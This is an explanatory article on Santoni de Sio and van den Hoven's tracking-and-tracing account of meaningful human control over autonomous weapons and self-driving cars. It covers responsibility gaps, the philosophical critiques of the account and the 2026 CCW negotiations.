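# Meaningful human control over autonomous systems: the tracking and tracing account from TU Delft

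## The autonomous weapons debate and the demand for human control

Meaningful human control is control over an autonomous system that keeps people morally responsible for what the system does. Diplomats, campaigners and philosophers mostly accept this but disagree about what it requires. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, proposed two necessary conditions. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking), and its actions must lead back to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for its effects (tracing). They meant the account to cover self-driving cars and other civilian machines too, but they started from a dispute about weapons and took the phrase "meaningful human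 control" from it.

### The weapons and the objections to them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once launched, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A remotely piloted drone doesn't count, because a pilot selects the target and fires. A missile that homes in on a ship doesn't count either if a sailor selected the ship. Some munitions circle over an area until their sensors detect an enemy radar, then dive on it. These do count, because the munition selects the particular radar, even though a person chose the area and the type of target.

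Governments have moved towards a similar description. In the *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), where states have discussed the subject for years, delegates provisionally agreed to describe such a system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. They accepted each formulation on the understanding that none was final until all were agreed.

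Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven listed Britain, Israel and Norway as countries already deploying autonomous weapons, and Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) described growing alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven sorted the ethical case against autonomous weapons into three objections. One concerns competence. The laws of armed conflict require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage, and use violence only when militarily necessary. Critics such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey doubt that robots of the near future can make these judgements. If they are right, giving robots military tasks would lead to more wrongful killing. But this objection depends on the limits of the technology, which could improve. If a machine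 ever distinguished civilians from fighters more reliably than frightened soldiers do, the objection would become an argument for using the machine.

Another objection is that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies, no matter how advanced the machine is. The Holy See has taken this position at the UN, and defenders of this position class autonomous weapons as *mala in se*, evil in themselves. Engineers can do nothing to answer this objection. It is also unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already share the intuition, such as someone who thinks the number of innocent deaths matters most.

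The remaining objection is that when such a weapon does what would otherwise be a war crime, or kills people by accident, it may be hard or impossible to hold anyone responsible. This objection shaped the Delft account more than any other did.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, in an article about machines that learn. He starts from the familiar rule that we blame people for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it. This rule works well enough for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves and is to blame if it departs from that specification, while the operator is to blame for misusing it.

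A machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Its behaviour depends partly on experience that nobody specified, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face cases that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility don't cover.

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied the worry to weapons in 2007. His central example was an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a human pilot did this, we would know whom to put on trial. If the aircraft instead runs on software that has learned from earlier missions, we have to consider each of the people involved in turn.

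The programmer built the software, tested it and warned the military that it would sometimes misidentify targets. She never wrote an instruction to attack people who surrender, and she could not have foreseen that the aircraft would learn to treat this kind of column as a threat. The commander ordered a lawful mission against enemy forces in that sector. He relied on a weapon that his armed forces had approved, and he didn't choose this column. The operator launched the aircraft and watched a display that marked the column as a hostile formation. He saw no white flags and had a few seconds to object.

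Each excuse has some merit. Sparrow also considered holding the aircraft itself responsible, but rejected the idea because punishing a machine makes little sense if it can't suffer. Everyone therefore has an excuse for the soldiers' deaths, even though the attack looks like a war crime. Sparrow thought that fighting a just war requires someone to be answerable for such deaths, so he concluded that deploying these weapons would be unethical.

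The commander's excuse may be weaker than the programmer's, because the programmer warned about misidentification and the commander deployed the weapon anyway. Sometimes that is surely reckless, and then there is no responsibility gap. But it is reckless only if the commander understood the warning well enough to foresee this sort of outcome. A general notice that errors may occur is little help in deciding when to keep the aircraft on the ground.

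A second reply is that the law could simply assign responsibility to someone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted this for some kinds of liability. Tort and strict liability require only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, so a state or manufacturer could be made to pay compensation. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. It would be unfair to convict a commander who lacked these just because somebody has to answer for the deaths, and the prosecution might well fail. This seems right, but if blame requires real control, someone has to make sure that a person has it before the weapon is launched.

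### A phrase that many states could accept

The term "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British disarmament organisation named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The British government had said its weapons would always be under human control. In a 2013 paper, Article 36 asked what sort of control the government meant and called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. In May 2014, the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons. Article 36 circulated a memorandum to the delegates, and several of them took up the phrase.

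The demand for meaningful human control spread fast. In 2015 more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers, joined by Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Denmark told the UN that all use of force must remain under such control, and Croatia said that a prohibition on weapons without it should not be unthinkable.

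Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quoted Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research on the appeal of the phrase "meaningful human control". She found "control" more precise than "in the loop" and less passive than "judgment". She also said that "meaningful" drew attention to the quality of the control, and that the phrase implied that humans are responsible for the decision in each individual attack.

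The United States has framed the requirement as human judgment rather than control. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a 2023 revision kept that wording. A commander who studies a sector, decides that an autonomous weapon is suitable and launches it has exercised judgment, even if nobody can influence what the weapon does for the next six hours. It is much less clear whether the commander has control during those hours. American officials have also stressed that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances. By 2025 some delegations at the UN saw growing agreement on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but combining the two terms did not settle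 the disagreement over them.

In a 2015 primer, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre complained that nobody had said what "meaningful human control" meant. Scharre had earlier led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, which had its own wording, but supporters of "meaningful human control" also saw the problem. Richard Moyes, who ran Article 36, wrote a paper with the political theorist Heather Roff to give the phrase more content.

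Horowitz and Scharre suggested that meaningful human control involves operators who make informed, conscious decisions, who know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether an attack is lawful, and who are properly trained on a properly tested weapon. This list is sensible, but it leaves open how much information is enough and which people in a long chain of command need it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that without a detailed theory, policy-makers don't know what regulations to write and engineers don't know what to build.

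The vagueness of "meaningful human control" was probably part of its appeal. Human Rights Watch counted nine states that had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons by November 2015, and it treated such a ban as equivalent to requiring meaningful human control. But a state that did not want a ban could also endorse the phrase by insisting that its existing procedures already met the standard.

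### In the loop but not in control

The phrase clearly rules out control in name only. Horowitz and Scharre described a person whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". At an air-defence console, such a person would launch a missile whenever the light showed that software had classified an incoming aircraft as hostile. He would literally be in the loop, because the missile could not launch unless he pressed the button. But he would also press it if the software had mistaken an airliner for a bomber, because the light would look the same.

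Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew several lessons from cases like this. The man can affect the launch but not the classification, which matters more morally. He lacks the information to question the light, and he may have no option except to press or not press. Even a substantial and intentional contribution to the attack would not be enough if he were too tired or rushed to respond properly, or if he didn't understand what the software could and could not do. Adding a human to a weapon therefore doesn't by itself ensure meaningful control, and it can make things worse by providing a convenient person to blame when the airliner is shot down.

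When the Delft philosophers wrote, there were two main answers to the question of where the human decision should go. The philosopher Peter Asaro and the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell held that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. This rule is attractive partly because circumstances change. A building that held soldiers in the morning may hold refugees by the afternoon, and only someone who decides close to the moment of attack can take that into account. Asaro also argued that the law requires human judgement before anyone takes a life, and that no one may delegate this judgement to a machine.

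Mark Roorda, a Dutch military lawyer, thought that NATO's existing targeting procedures could preserve meaningful human control. Under these procedures, a commander sets objectives, and staff develop targets, analyse which weapon would suit them and plan the mission. The commander decides what to use, and the staff assess the results after the attack. Lawyers can examine a plan along the way. On this view, people exercise control by deciding which weapon to send, where, and against what, so an autonomous weapon sent this way remains under their control.

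Roorda rightly points out that much of ordinary warfare would fail the test if control required a decision at the last moment. A cruise missile may fly for an hour or more after launch, and the people who planned the strike made the important choices beforehand, yet nobody calls the missile uncontrolled. But the comparison with autonomous weapons is weaker than it first seems. The planners of a cruise missile strike choose a particular building, while the planners of an autonomous attack may choose only a category of target and an area to search, leaving the weapon to identify what falls into the category. This matters less when the targets are enemy warships on the open sea than when they are armed men in a town.

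The man at the console makes his decision as near in time as possible, so his case shows that a near-time human decision isn't sufficient for real control. This doesn't refute Asaro and O'Connell, who claimed that such a decision is always necessary. A case of real control without one would refute them, and Roorda believed he had such a case.

Others proposed better training for commanders, or making programmers more aware of their moral responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted that any of these measures might be necessary, or even sufficient, but argued that nobody could tell without first working out what meaningful human control is.

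### The Geneva talks in November 2026

Diplomats have kept negotiating without a settled answer. The UN's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory committee (United Nations, 2026, transcript). The CCW's Seventh Review Conference then took up the matter in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. On the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'*, 2026). Two days later, the International Committee of the Red Cross used the old phrase in the headline of a statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), which urged governments to act without delay if they want to keep such control when force is used.

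Most states wanted a treaty. Midway through the week, the main campaign coalition, Stop Killer Robots, published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and Reuters put the figure at around 100. Binding rules need not mean a complete ban, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the nine of 2015. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a large majority was not enough.

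The most detailed account of what happened next is Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold favours a treaty. A majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, its supporters made successive concessions, changing the "protocol" first to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements, and then to an instrument whose legal force the text did not mention. At about two in the morning, the draft still provided for states to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three the draft contained neither.

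States adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold quotes it. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, presented this as a decision by all 128 states to start drafting over the next two years, in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Løvold called the same decision a failure to launch negotiations. States have agreed to work on a text, which may turn out to be binding or optional, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) also reported. Because the mandate requires consensus, any party can block the result, and some observers and former military officials now say that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention.

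## The philosophical argument for tracking and tracing

Philosophers have debated control for centuries, mostly to determine whether people are ever responsible for their actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven noticed that writers on robot ethics had made little use of this work, and built their account of meaningful human control on it.

### Why compatibilism

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can be responsible for actions caused by factors such as genes, upbringing and circumstances. Incompatibilists think they can't. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians (unrelated to the political movement), hold that humans have a special power to escape these causes and are responsible because of it. Others, the free will sceptics, hold that nobody has such a power, so nobody is ever responsible. Compatibilists think that a person can be responsible for an action even if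 it has a complete causal explanation.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions are causally determined. A compatibilist can ask which kinds of causal process make a person responsible, and whether a process that runs through a machine could be one of them. If responsibility instead depends on a power that only humans have, it may seem to vanish whenever a human hands a decision to a machine. And if no one is ever responsible for anything, as sceptics hold, there is no responsibility to preserve.

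The tracking and tracing account needs a compatibilist theory that requires a capacity for rational control, as present-day ones do. Hobbes and Hume thought an action free if it came from the person's own desires rather than from outside force. That test is too weak, because a person with a severe mental disorder may act on his own desires, and the man at the air-defence console presses his button intentionally.

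The case against libertarianism is weaker than it looks. A libertarian could say that a commander freely decides to launch a weapon and is responsible for whatever she could foresee, even if the weapon has no special power. But the Delft philosophers took no side in the general debate. They wanted a good analysis of control and thought the best one available was compatibilist.

### Guidance control

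The analysis comes from *Responsibility and Control* (1998) by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who call the control needed for responsibility "guidance control". It requires that the action come from a decision mechanism that responds to reasons, and that this mechanism be the agent's own.

A mechanism responds to reasons if it lets the person recognise strong reasons and act on them across a broad enough range of circumstances. Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises this standard in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* as requiring the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances but to act on them in only some. A thief who knows why he shouldn't steal, and would stop if the owner begged him to, is therefore responsible when he steals. Someone whose severe agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help an injured neighbour is not responsible for failing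 to help, even though he recognises the reason to do so.

Fischer and Ravizza refer to other circumstances to describe the mechanism that actually operated. This doesn't imply that the person could have brought about a different outcome. In one of their examples, a learner driver turns right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to do anything else, her instructor would have forced the car to the right. She still guided the car, because her own responsive mechanism produced the turn.

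Ownership means taking responsibility for the mechanism. The person must see that her decisions have effects in the world and that others may praise or blame her for them, and she must base both beliefs appropriately on her evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she knew what she was relying on. Ownership is missing in cases of brainwashing and subliminal persuasion, where a person may respond to reasons well, but through a mechanism that someone else implanted.

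### The machine as part of the mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven pointed to philosophers such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that a mind can extend into the things a person uses, as when someone with a failing memory relies on a notebook. If an autonomous weapon is likewise part of the mechanism through which a commander acts, we can apply Fischer and Ravizza's questions about a single person to the commander and weapon together.

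This step is more a proposal than a proof, but it is reasonable. Someone who doubts that a notebook could be part of anyone's mind can still accept that commanders act through weapons. The greater difficulty is that a weapon involves many people. In Fischer and Ravizza's cases, one person has the reasons, understands the mechanism and performs the action. With an autonomous weapon, the commander may have the reasons, the programmer may understand the mechanism and the operator may press the final button. Both conditions need rewording to cover cases where different people fill these roles.

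### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge to reword reason-responsiveness. Nozick wanted to explain why a true and justified belief may not count as knowledge. In their example, you are watching Federer beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final. You go to make coffee, come back in time for match point and switch off, sure that Federer is champion. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing last year's final, which Federer had won. He also won this year's match after it resumed. Your belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost this year.

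Nozick therefore required knowledge of a proposition P to satisfy two conditionals, besides P's being true and the person's believing it:

- If P were not the case, the person would not believe P.
- If P were the case, the person would believe P.

For a weapon, let P be "there are children at the target", and replace the belief with the system's report. The system tracks the presence of children if it would report them were they there, and would not report them were they absent. In elementary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so "if there are children, the system reports them" is true of a broken sensor pointed at an empty field. The sensor fails Nozick's test because it would not report children if they were there.

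No statistical system satisfies such conditionals without exception. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allowed for a reasonable threshold of reliability that depends on the purpose, but didn't say how to set it. They also noted that tracking depends on what the users know. A fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but not for one that doesn't.

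A weapon must track moral reasons as well as facts. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, calls these "reason-tracking" and "world-tracking". The 2018 paper's illustration does not separate the two, because replacing the children with young men carrying explosives changes both the facts and the commander's reasons. A truce until nightfall separates them better, because the same soldiers are in the same house but the commander now has a strong moral reason not to attack. A drone that recognises soldiers flawlessly and attacks anyway fails to track her reasons. It would fail to track the facts if it followed her instruction to spare schools but mistook the school for a barracks.

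The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices separate the humans from the effects. Someone must be able to show that the system responds to these reasons, so a system that merely happens to respond well doesn't qualify. The reasons may be those of designers or legislators, not only the operator's.

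### The wolf and the husky

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrated tracking with a program that distinguishes photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. In their example, it "unfailingly classifies new pictures", but only by detecting snow, which appeared in most of its training photographs of wolves and not in those of huskies.

In the original experiment, reported in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier. They picked 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. It mislabelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

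Both of Nozick's conditionals therefore fail. If the animal were not a wolf, the program might still answer "wolf", and if it were a wolf, the program might not. Yet its answers would look perfect on pictures like the 20 it learned from. To find out what a system tracks, testers therefore need cases in which the property they care about occurs without the features that usually accompany it, or those features occur without the property. Because the researchers built the flaw in, the experiment is not evidence of how often such flaws arise by accident.

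Ribeiro and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people would notice. They showed ten of the program's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students said they would trust the program in the real world. After they saw which parts of each picture had produced the answer, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25. The group was small, and the study had no comparison group that took a second look without the explanations. Still, before seeing the explanations, more than a third of these trained observers said they would trust a system that failed to track.

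### Tracing

A system may respond well to somebody's reasons even if nobody understands it or accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compared such a system to a brainwashed person and reworked Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition to exclude it.

The argument for tracing begins with a drunk driver who causes a serious accident. At the moment of the crash, he may be too incapacitated to meet any condition of responsibility. We still blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving, so his responsibility traces back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

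The driver example involves one man at two different times, but autonomous systems involve several people and a machine that makes some of the decisions, as in a modern cockpit. A collision avoidance system can steer an aircraft away from another faster than a pilot can. Pilots normally defer to it in an emergency, but they sometimes ought to override it, for example when the other pilot has obviously overridden his own. Van den Hoven argued in 1998 that a pilot must check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and the system then prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the omission.

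But no pilot can inspect everything, so he relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them failed in their duty, responsibility may trace back to that person rather than the pilot. It also follows that designers must build the cockpit so that a pilot can check it without undue difficulty.

The tracing condition has two parts. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, at least one must

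- understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects.

The same person must meet both parts.

### Preventing harm

The pilot's check would have settled whom to blame, and it might also have prevented the collision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insisted on this preventive side of tracing, and wanted people along the chain who are able and motivated to stop harm before it happens.

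Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, developed the point by dividing the responsibility gap into four. The culpability gap is the one Matthias described. It arises, for example, after an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their own decisions to others. Their example is a doctor who can't tell a patient why the diagnostic software reached its result. A public accountability gap arises when a public agency relies on a private contractor's software and can't explain the agency's decisions to citizens. These three gaps concern explanations or blame after the event. An active responsibility gap arises earlier, when people who design or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm. An example is a manager who sincerely believes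 that her product's side effects are not her concern.

The words "in a position to understand" are too weak if tracing is meant to close this last gap. A commander with an unopened manual on her desk is in a position to understand the weapon. We can fairly blame her for not reading it, but she won't prevent anything. Elsewhere, the 2018 paper sets a higher standard that suits this purpose better. Under that standard, a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if commanders don't perceive its actions as their own, however strict their legal duty.

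Thinking about prevention also gives an answer to Matthias's worry about unpredictable machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci replied that a properly trained commander can be culpable for knowingly deploying an unpredictable weapon that then kills civilians, even though she couldn't foresee those particular deaths.

Some philosophers doubt that every responsibility gap needs closing. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse when nobody is at fault, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable. They object to Simpson and Müller's standard, a risk of failure "as low as technologically feasible", because it would in practice let engineers decide how much risk the public must bear. Their objection is a good reason to involve the public in setting the standard,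 but it doesn't show that a blameless accident is a problem once the standard is fair.

### Two weapons cases

The conditions supported Sharkey's doubts about competence when applied to the weapons of 2018. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that existing robots could not track the commanders' legal reasons or the relevant facts, such as whether a civilian only appears to be fighting.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accepted part of Roorda's defence of NATO's targeting procedures, agreeing that control doesn't require a last-minute decision and that legal duties help determine who is responsible for an attack. This makes the account less vulnerable to Longo's objection that equating responsibility with control presupposes an agent who can always intervene deliberately and with full awareness. Tracing allows the crucial understanding to come hours before the attack.

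They rejected Roorda's assumption that existing procedures would be enough. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, had listed what a general would need to consider before using an autonomous drone, including whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off in time, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A procedure that requires her to assess all this does not ensure that she can.

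Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described a commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of armed conflict, perhaps because it can't tell civilians from soldiers. She uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack, and gains the military advantage she wanted. They counted this weapon as under meaningful human control. Tracing holds because she understood the weapon and her own responsibility. They argued that tracking holds too, because the weapon served her reasons and responded to the features of the battlefield that mattered to her.

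They are surely right that she is culpable, but it is hard to see how the weapon meets the tracking condition as they worded it. They wrote that it responds to her "(wrong) relevant moral reasons", but the most relevant moral reason is presumably that civilians will die, and the weapon doesn't respond to that. If any reason that moves a commander counts, the word "moral" adds nothing. If only good reasons count, as Veluwenkamp thinks Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires, the weapon fails the condition, and a deliberate war crime falls outside meaningful human control.

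They reply that meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally good but not sufficient. Control in general does not guarantee moral goodness, since a poisoner may control the dose exactly. The reply explains how a controlled weapon can do wrong, but not how this weapon satisfies the condition.

Fischer and Ravizza's treatment of people like the thief suggests a better defence. The thief is responsible because he could have responded to the reasons against stealing, even though he didn't. The commander could likewise have responded to the presence of civilians by leaving the weapon in its hangar. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later said that the human parts of a sociotechnical system can be the parts that respond to reasons. Such a system consists of a device together with the people, surroundings, rules and institutions through which it works. On this reading, the commander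 and her weapon together satisfy tracking, at least until launch. But almost any weapon would then satisfy tracking in the hands of a sane commander.

The paper also seems to conclude here that the weapon is under control because it meets both the tracking and tracing conditions. That follows only if the two are jointly sufficient, but the paper presents them as necessary conditions and doesn't argue that they are jointly sufficient.

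In the other case, nobody intends harm. The programmers know exactly what the weapon can't do, but they don't feel responsible for its use because they assume the commanders will decide when it is suitable. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience with it. Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. Nobody here does both, so there is a responsibility gap despite the programmers' knowledge.

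### Is one informed person enough?

Read literally, the tracing condition is one the army could satisfy in this case by adding one analyst who understood the weapon and knew that people would blame her for its effects, even if she had no power to stop a launch. The 2021 restatement is somewhat stricter. It requires such a person for each relevant action of the system, and she must have the capacity to live up to her role. Longo, drawing on work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, lists causal power among the requirements of effective oversight, and the original definition should have included it.

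Even a powerful and well-informed person may be only one contributor among many. Longo describes how blame can move along a chain. The designers say they built only an early framework, the data scientists say they only chose the metrics, the managers say they relied on expert advice, and the operators say the system acted by itself. One person who meets the tracing condition could end up taking the blame for everyone else.

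In March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and prosecutors later charged the operator on board. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci thought it too simple to treat her as the only person in control. Uber had chosen to test features that were not yet safe on public roads, and the state's authorities had allowed the tests to attract technology companies. "At least one" is therefore best read as a minimum, since it can establish that somebody is answerable without ruling out that others are too.

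Longo's version of tracing lets the chain end in a "human or institution". This has some appeal, since an institution can pay compensation and change its procedures, and there may be no individual who understands the whole of a large system. But the army in the second weapons case is also an institution, and its programmers and commanders together had all the required understanding. If that were enough, tracing would hold in the case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used to show how it fails. The chain could end in an institution only if the institution had some way of bringing the programmers' knowledge to the commanders before they launched the weapon.

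## Whose reasons count, and what designers must build

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, but the 2018 paper gave little detail on whose reasons are relevant or what an engineer should do when they conflict. Most of the work on these questions has come from TU Delft, as has some of the most searching criticism of the account. Philosophers there worked on the questions with traffic engineers, roboticists, computer scientists and designers. The Dutch Research Council helped fund a project on automated driving, a programme called AiTech brought together researchers from four faculties, and the university now has a Centre for Meaningful Human Control. These researchers practise value-sensitive design, which means turning moral values into design requirements before a technology is built.

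### Ordering reasons by distance

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) begins with a model of driving that the psychologist John Michon published in 1985. Michon distinguished three levels of control. A driver plans the trip at the strategic level, carries out manoeuvres such as overtaking at the tactical level, and steers and brakes at the operational level.

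The model suits automated cars, because software can take over the lower levels while the driver keeps the strategic one. But it makes control too easy to achieve. A passenger who tells a car to take her home would count as in control because the car goes there, even if she understands little about how it drives. The model also applies to both software and people, although only people can be responsible for a crash.

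Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore replaced the three levels with a scale of reasons, ordered by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. When a car turns right, the driver may intend to turn right, to leave the motorway, to get home, and to sleep well before work. The first of these reasons is the most proximal and the last is the most distal. Traffic laws and the social values behind them are usually more distal still. Distal reasons tend to be more complex and further from the behaviour in time, and they take effect through more proximal ones. Only the order matters, so an operator's intention to steer a Mars rover round a crater is still the most proximal reason in that system, even though the rover may respond about 14 minutes late.

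On this view, designers and lawmakers can share control of a car they never sit in, provided that it responds to their reasons.

A fatal crash in 2016 shows why distal reasons matter as well as proximal ones. A Tesla Model S running on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot was partial driving automation (SAE Level 2), which steers and controls speed while the driver must supervise constantly and remains responsible. The company said that he had ignored several warnings. If we consider only his proximal reasons, the car was under his control, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car failed to respond to that more distal reason. Its sensors missed the lorry, and it had failed to detect earlier that he was not ready to intervene, when it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency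 lane.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concluded that more automation can mean more human control. This is plausible for the Tesla, since few drivers would object to a car that stops when they stop paying attention. It is less obvious when the car overrides what the driver wants.

They illustrated the problem with two simple rules, which together make the car respond to the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their story, Lucy is driving manually through fog towards a wreck she can't see. Her car lets her steer until her intention to go straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely, and then it swerves round the wreck. John reaches the same wreck on autopilot. He knows he ought to help but tries to accelerate away. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over, and tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help.

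Lucy would presumably be grateful for what her car did. John has lost control of his car, but the lawmakers who wrote the duty to rescue have gained some control over it. A vehicle can therefore be under more human control even when its driver has less.

The rules also treat distance as if it were importance. If a driver steers across a solid line to avoid a child, her intention conflicts with a more distal traffic law, so the first rule makes the car refuse. The value of the child's life is more distal still, but no rule lets it override the law. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offered the rules only as an example, and said that other policies could give drivers more freedom. They accepted that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. Designers can use the scale to list and arrange the candidate reasons, but they need some other basis for choosing between them.

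In the same paper, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio preferred to treat tracking and tracing, previously necessary conditions, as criteria that a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree. This makes them more useful to an engineer comparing two versions of a car, neither of which responds perfectly, but less useful to a regulator who has to approve or reject one of them, because the regulator needs to know how much control is enough.

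### Reasons that move people and reasons that justify

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used the word "reasons" to cover intentions, plans, values and norms. Veluwenkamp objected that this obscures an important distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, which many philosophers describe as a belief paired with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

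The distinction applies at every point on the proximity scale. A driver may be wrong that the next turning leads to her exit, or that an early night will help her at work.

Veluwenkamp argued that tracking must concern normative reasons, because the theory of responsibility behind it does. A drug addict with an irresistible craving has motivating reasons, since she wants the high and believes the drug will produce it. If responding to these were enough for control, she would have it, but she doesn't, because she can't act on the good reasons she has to stop. Likewise, a machine that responds only to its user's motivating reasons is responding to the wrong kind of reasons.

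This is convincing, and it explains John's case better than intentions do, because the people in the wreck give him a reason to stop even if he has no desire to. But Veluwenkamp's correction changes what designers should aim for more than what they can measure. A car has no direct access to facts about what people ought to do, so its designers must rely on laws, stated plans and consultation as evidence of those facts, and they will sometimes get them wrong.

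It also raises a problem about responsibility. Some reasons are agent-relative, which means that they refer to the person who has them. I may have a reason to visit my mother because she is *my* mother. Others are agent-neutral. If the reason for the visit is the happiness it would produce, then anyone who could produce as much happiness by visiting her has the same reason. Classical utilitarians and many other consequentialists think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp argued that the Delft account is incompatible with their view, from three premises:

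- Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
- Tracking plays an important role in this, because the people whose reasons the system tracks are supposed to be the ones in control.
- If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking can't play this role, because no reason belongs to one person rather than another.

He defended the first premise with the example of a system that always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. That aim is lofty, but it doesn't tell us whom to hold responsible if someone is killed unjustly. John's car illustrates the third premise. If the injured people give John, the car's designer and the legislator the same reason for the car to stop, the car's response to that reason doesn't show which of them is responsible for the stop.

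Veluwenkamp saw three ways forward. Defenders of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject a popular family of moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but they could no longer use theories of individual responsibility to support the account. Or they could accept that tracking doesn't help to assign responsibility. They would then use tracking only to judge whether a system responds to the right reasons and facts, and rely on tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

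He thought the last option the most plausible, and that seems right, because a standard for cars and weapons shouldn't depend on who wins a long dispute in moral theory. The drawback is that the account then has to rely more on tracing.

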